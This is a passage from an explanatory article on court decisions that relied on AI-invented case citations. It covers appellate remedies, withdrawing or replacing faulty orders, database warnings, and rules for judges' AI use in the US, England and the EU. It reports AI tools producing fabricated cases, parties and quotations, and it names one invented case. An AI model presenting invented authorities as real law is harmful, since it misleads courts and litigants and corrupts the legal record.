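A reasonable rule would be for appeals courts to send a ruling back when the judge had a real choice and an invented authority materially affected the decision. If real law permits only the result the judge reached, the appeals court should uphold the ruling and correct the citation itself. Courts should be slow to find that people without lawyers have forfeited an objection. This rule would require judgement about what was material, but an automatic rule would also require judgement about whether it covers a real case with a false quotation, or an invented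 case cited beside three real ones for a settled point.

Practice varies between states and between cases. *Payne* comes close to what Mixon wants, but the Georgia Supreme Court didn't announce a general rule. In California, *Torres* is a published precedent, while *H.C. v. Contreras* is unpublished, so lawyers there generally can't cite it.

### Repairing the record

Reversing a ruling doesn't remove it from the court's files or from copies that other people have made. Courts have several ways to deal with the faulty document:

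- Withdrawal cancels an opinion without immediately replacing it, as in the CorMedix case.
- A substituted opinion takes the place of the original, as in Mississippi.
- Striking a filing removes all or part of it from consideration. Charlotin lists a Canadian immigration case in which the Federal Court struck a memorandum with six invented authorities and removed it from the record. An American appeals court struck only part of another litigant's brief.
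- A docket note tells later readers that the court has withdrawn or replaced something.

Wingate defended removing the original order by arguing that people, including those without lawyers, might otherwise cite it in later cases. The concern is fair, since lawyers were quick to cite the CorMedix opinion. The clerk's office kept a copy of the original, and the docket recorded that a new order replaced it on 23 July. Wingate also wrote that no policy required the court to mark a corrected opinion as substantively changed.

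The state's lawyers argued that everyone was entitled to a complete record, especially because an appeal was likely, according to News from the States. When the case was appealed, the Fifth Circuit could read the original order only because the state had attached it to a later motion. Smith wrote that the judges were "grateful" and "lucky" to have it. From a docket note alone, they would have learned that the order had changed, but not that the first version named 11 false plaintiffs.

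Courts could address both concerns by keeping the faulty order available with "withdrawn, do not cite" marked on every page. The replacement should carry its real date, link to the original and list what changed. When the White House deleted its notes of earlier changes to its corrected health report, it caused readers much the same trouble as the Mississippi court had.

Courts also have to check the entire replacement order. The first corrected order in Mississippi removed the invented parties but still cited an invented case. In *Payne*, the Georgia Supreme Court guarded against this by requiring a new order with no false citations and not letting the lawyers draft it.

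### How databases display invented citations

A court that describes a false citation in a decision often has to repeat it. Westlaw and Lexis put notices near the top of these decisions and leave the false citation in the text without a link, according to the UNC Law Library. Westlaw says that an AI tool used by a party or lawyer probably generated the citations, and that they are "not attributable to the Court".

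That wording suits an opinion disciplining a lawyer but would be wrong on an order in which the judge relied on the invented case. In its newer notice, which has a red exclamation mark in a pink triangle, Lexis says only that the decision contains "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". In June 2026 Lexis also planned to let readers jump to the first suspected citation and see whether the case, quotation or holding was false. This would help more than a general warning, because most citations in the opinion may be sound.

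Only people who read the decision in those databases see these notices. Someone who downloads the court's own file may see no warning. Even a warning in the file can get lost. For example, the invented decision that both databases briefly carried after *Mata* had a watermark saying not to cite it.

A model could pick up a false citation in the same way. Legal retrieval software usually splits long decisions into passages, so it might give the model a paragraph containing the invented case without the warning from the top of the page. A model trained on copies of the decision might also learn the case name and reproduce it. Developers could reduce the risk by attaching the warning to each affected passage and checking every citation in the model's answer.

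Searching by name alone won't reliably protect a later reader either. A search for "Twigg" may turn up *Twigg v. BSN Sports*, a real federal case unrelated to the dog. Charlotin lists that case because a lawyer in it also submitted false citations.

By June 2026, only one other court had cited the invented case in *Mata*, and it did so as an example of the danger. That is reassuring about judges' published opinions, but it doesn't show how often the case appears in briefs or chatbot answers.

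### Rules for judges' own use

At the end of July 2025, after the CorMedix opinion and Wingate's first order had appeared, the administrative office of the US federal courts circulated interim guidance on AI. It lets courts use and test AI tools but warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. Under the guidance, users should verify what the tools produce, remain accountable for it and consider whether to disclose their use. It also encourages individual courts to adopt their own policies, so practices can differ between courts.

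Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently and staff to attach a Westlaw printout of each cited case. The printouts should prevent citations to nonexistent cases, but staff would have to check the court's own file to catch an invented party or witness. Neals's office already had a rule against using AI for research and drafting, but the intern used it anyway.

Disclosure would help the parties know what to check. A federal judge in Texas told *The Wall Street Journal* about using AI in a case involving state election law. When the Fifth Circuit reviewed one of his election rulings in February 2026, the court couldn't tell whether this was the case he had meant, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). A short note in the ruling could have settled the question. Judges may reasonably object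 that they don't list every search or conversation with a clerk, but a note is more useful when a model has drafted text or summarised evidence.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for England and Wales describes AI as potentially useful for summarising text, but advises against using it for legal analysis or for research the judge can't verify. Judges generally don't have to disclose their preparatory work. English lawyers often draft the formal order that records a result, but the judge gives the reasons separately, so there is less opportunity for a lawyer's invented case to become part of the court's reasoning.

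The European Union's AI Act puts some of the responsibility on suppliers. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts or law, or apply the law to a case. Tools for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, are excluded. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document and test the systems, and design them to keep logs and allow human oversight. Courts will have to assign trained people to supervise the systems, among other duties. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

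Even then, the high-risk rules may not apply when a clerk uses an ordinary chatbot. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on what its supplier intends it to be used for, and companies sell general chatbots for almost any kind of writing. A court that buys a specialised research tool could therefore get detailed documentation and logs, but if a clerk uses a public chatbot, the judge has only the draft to inspect.
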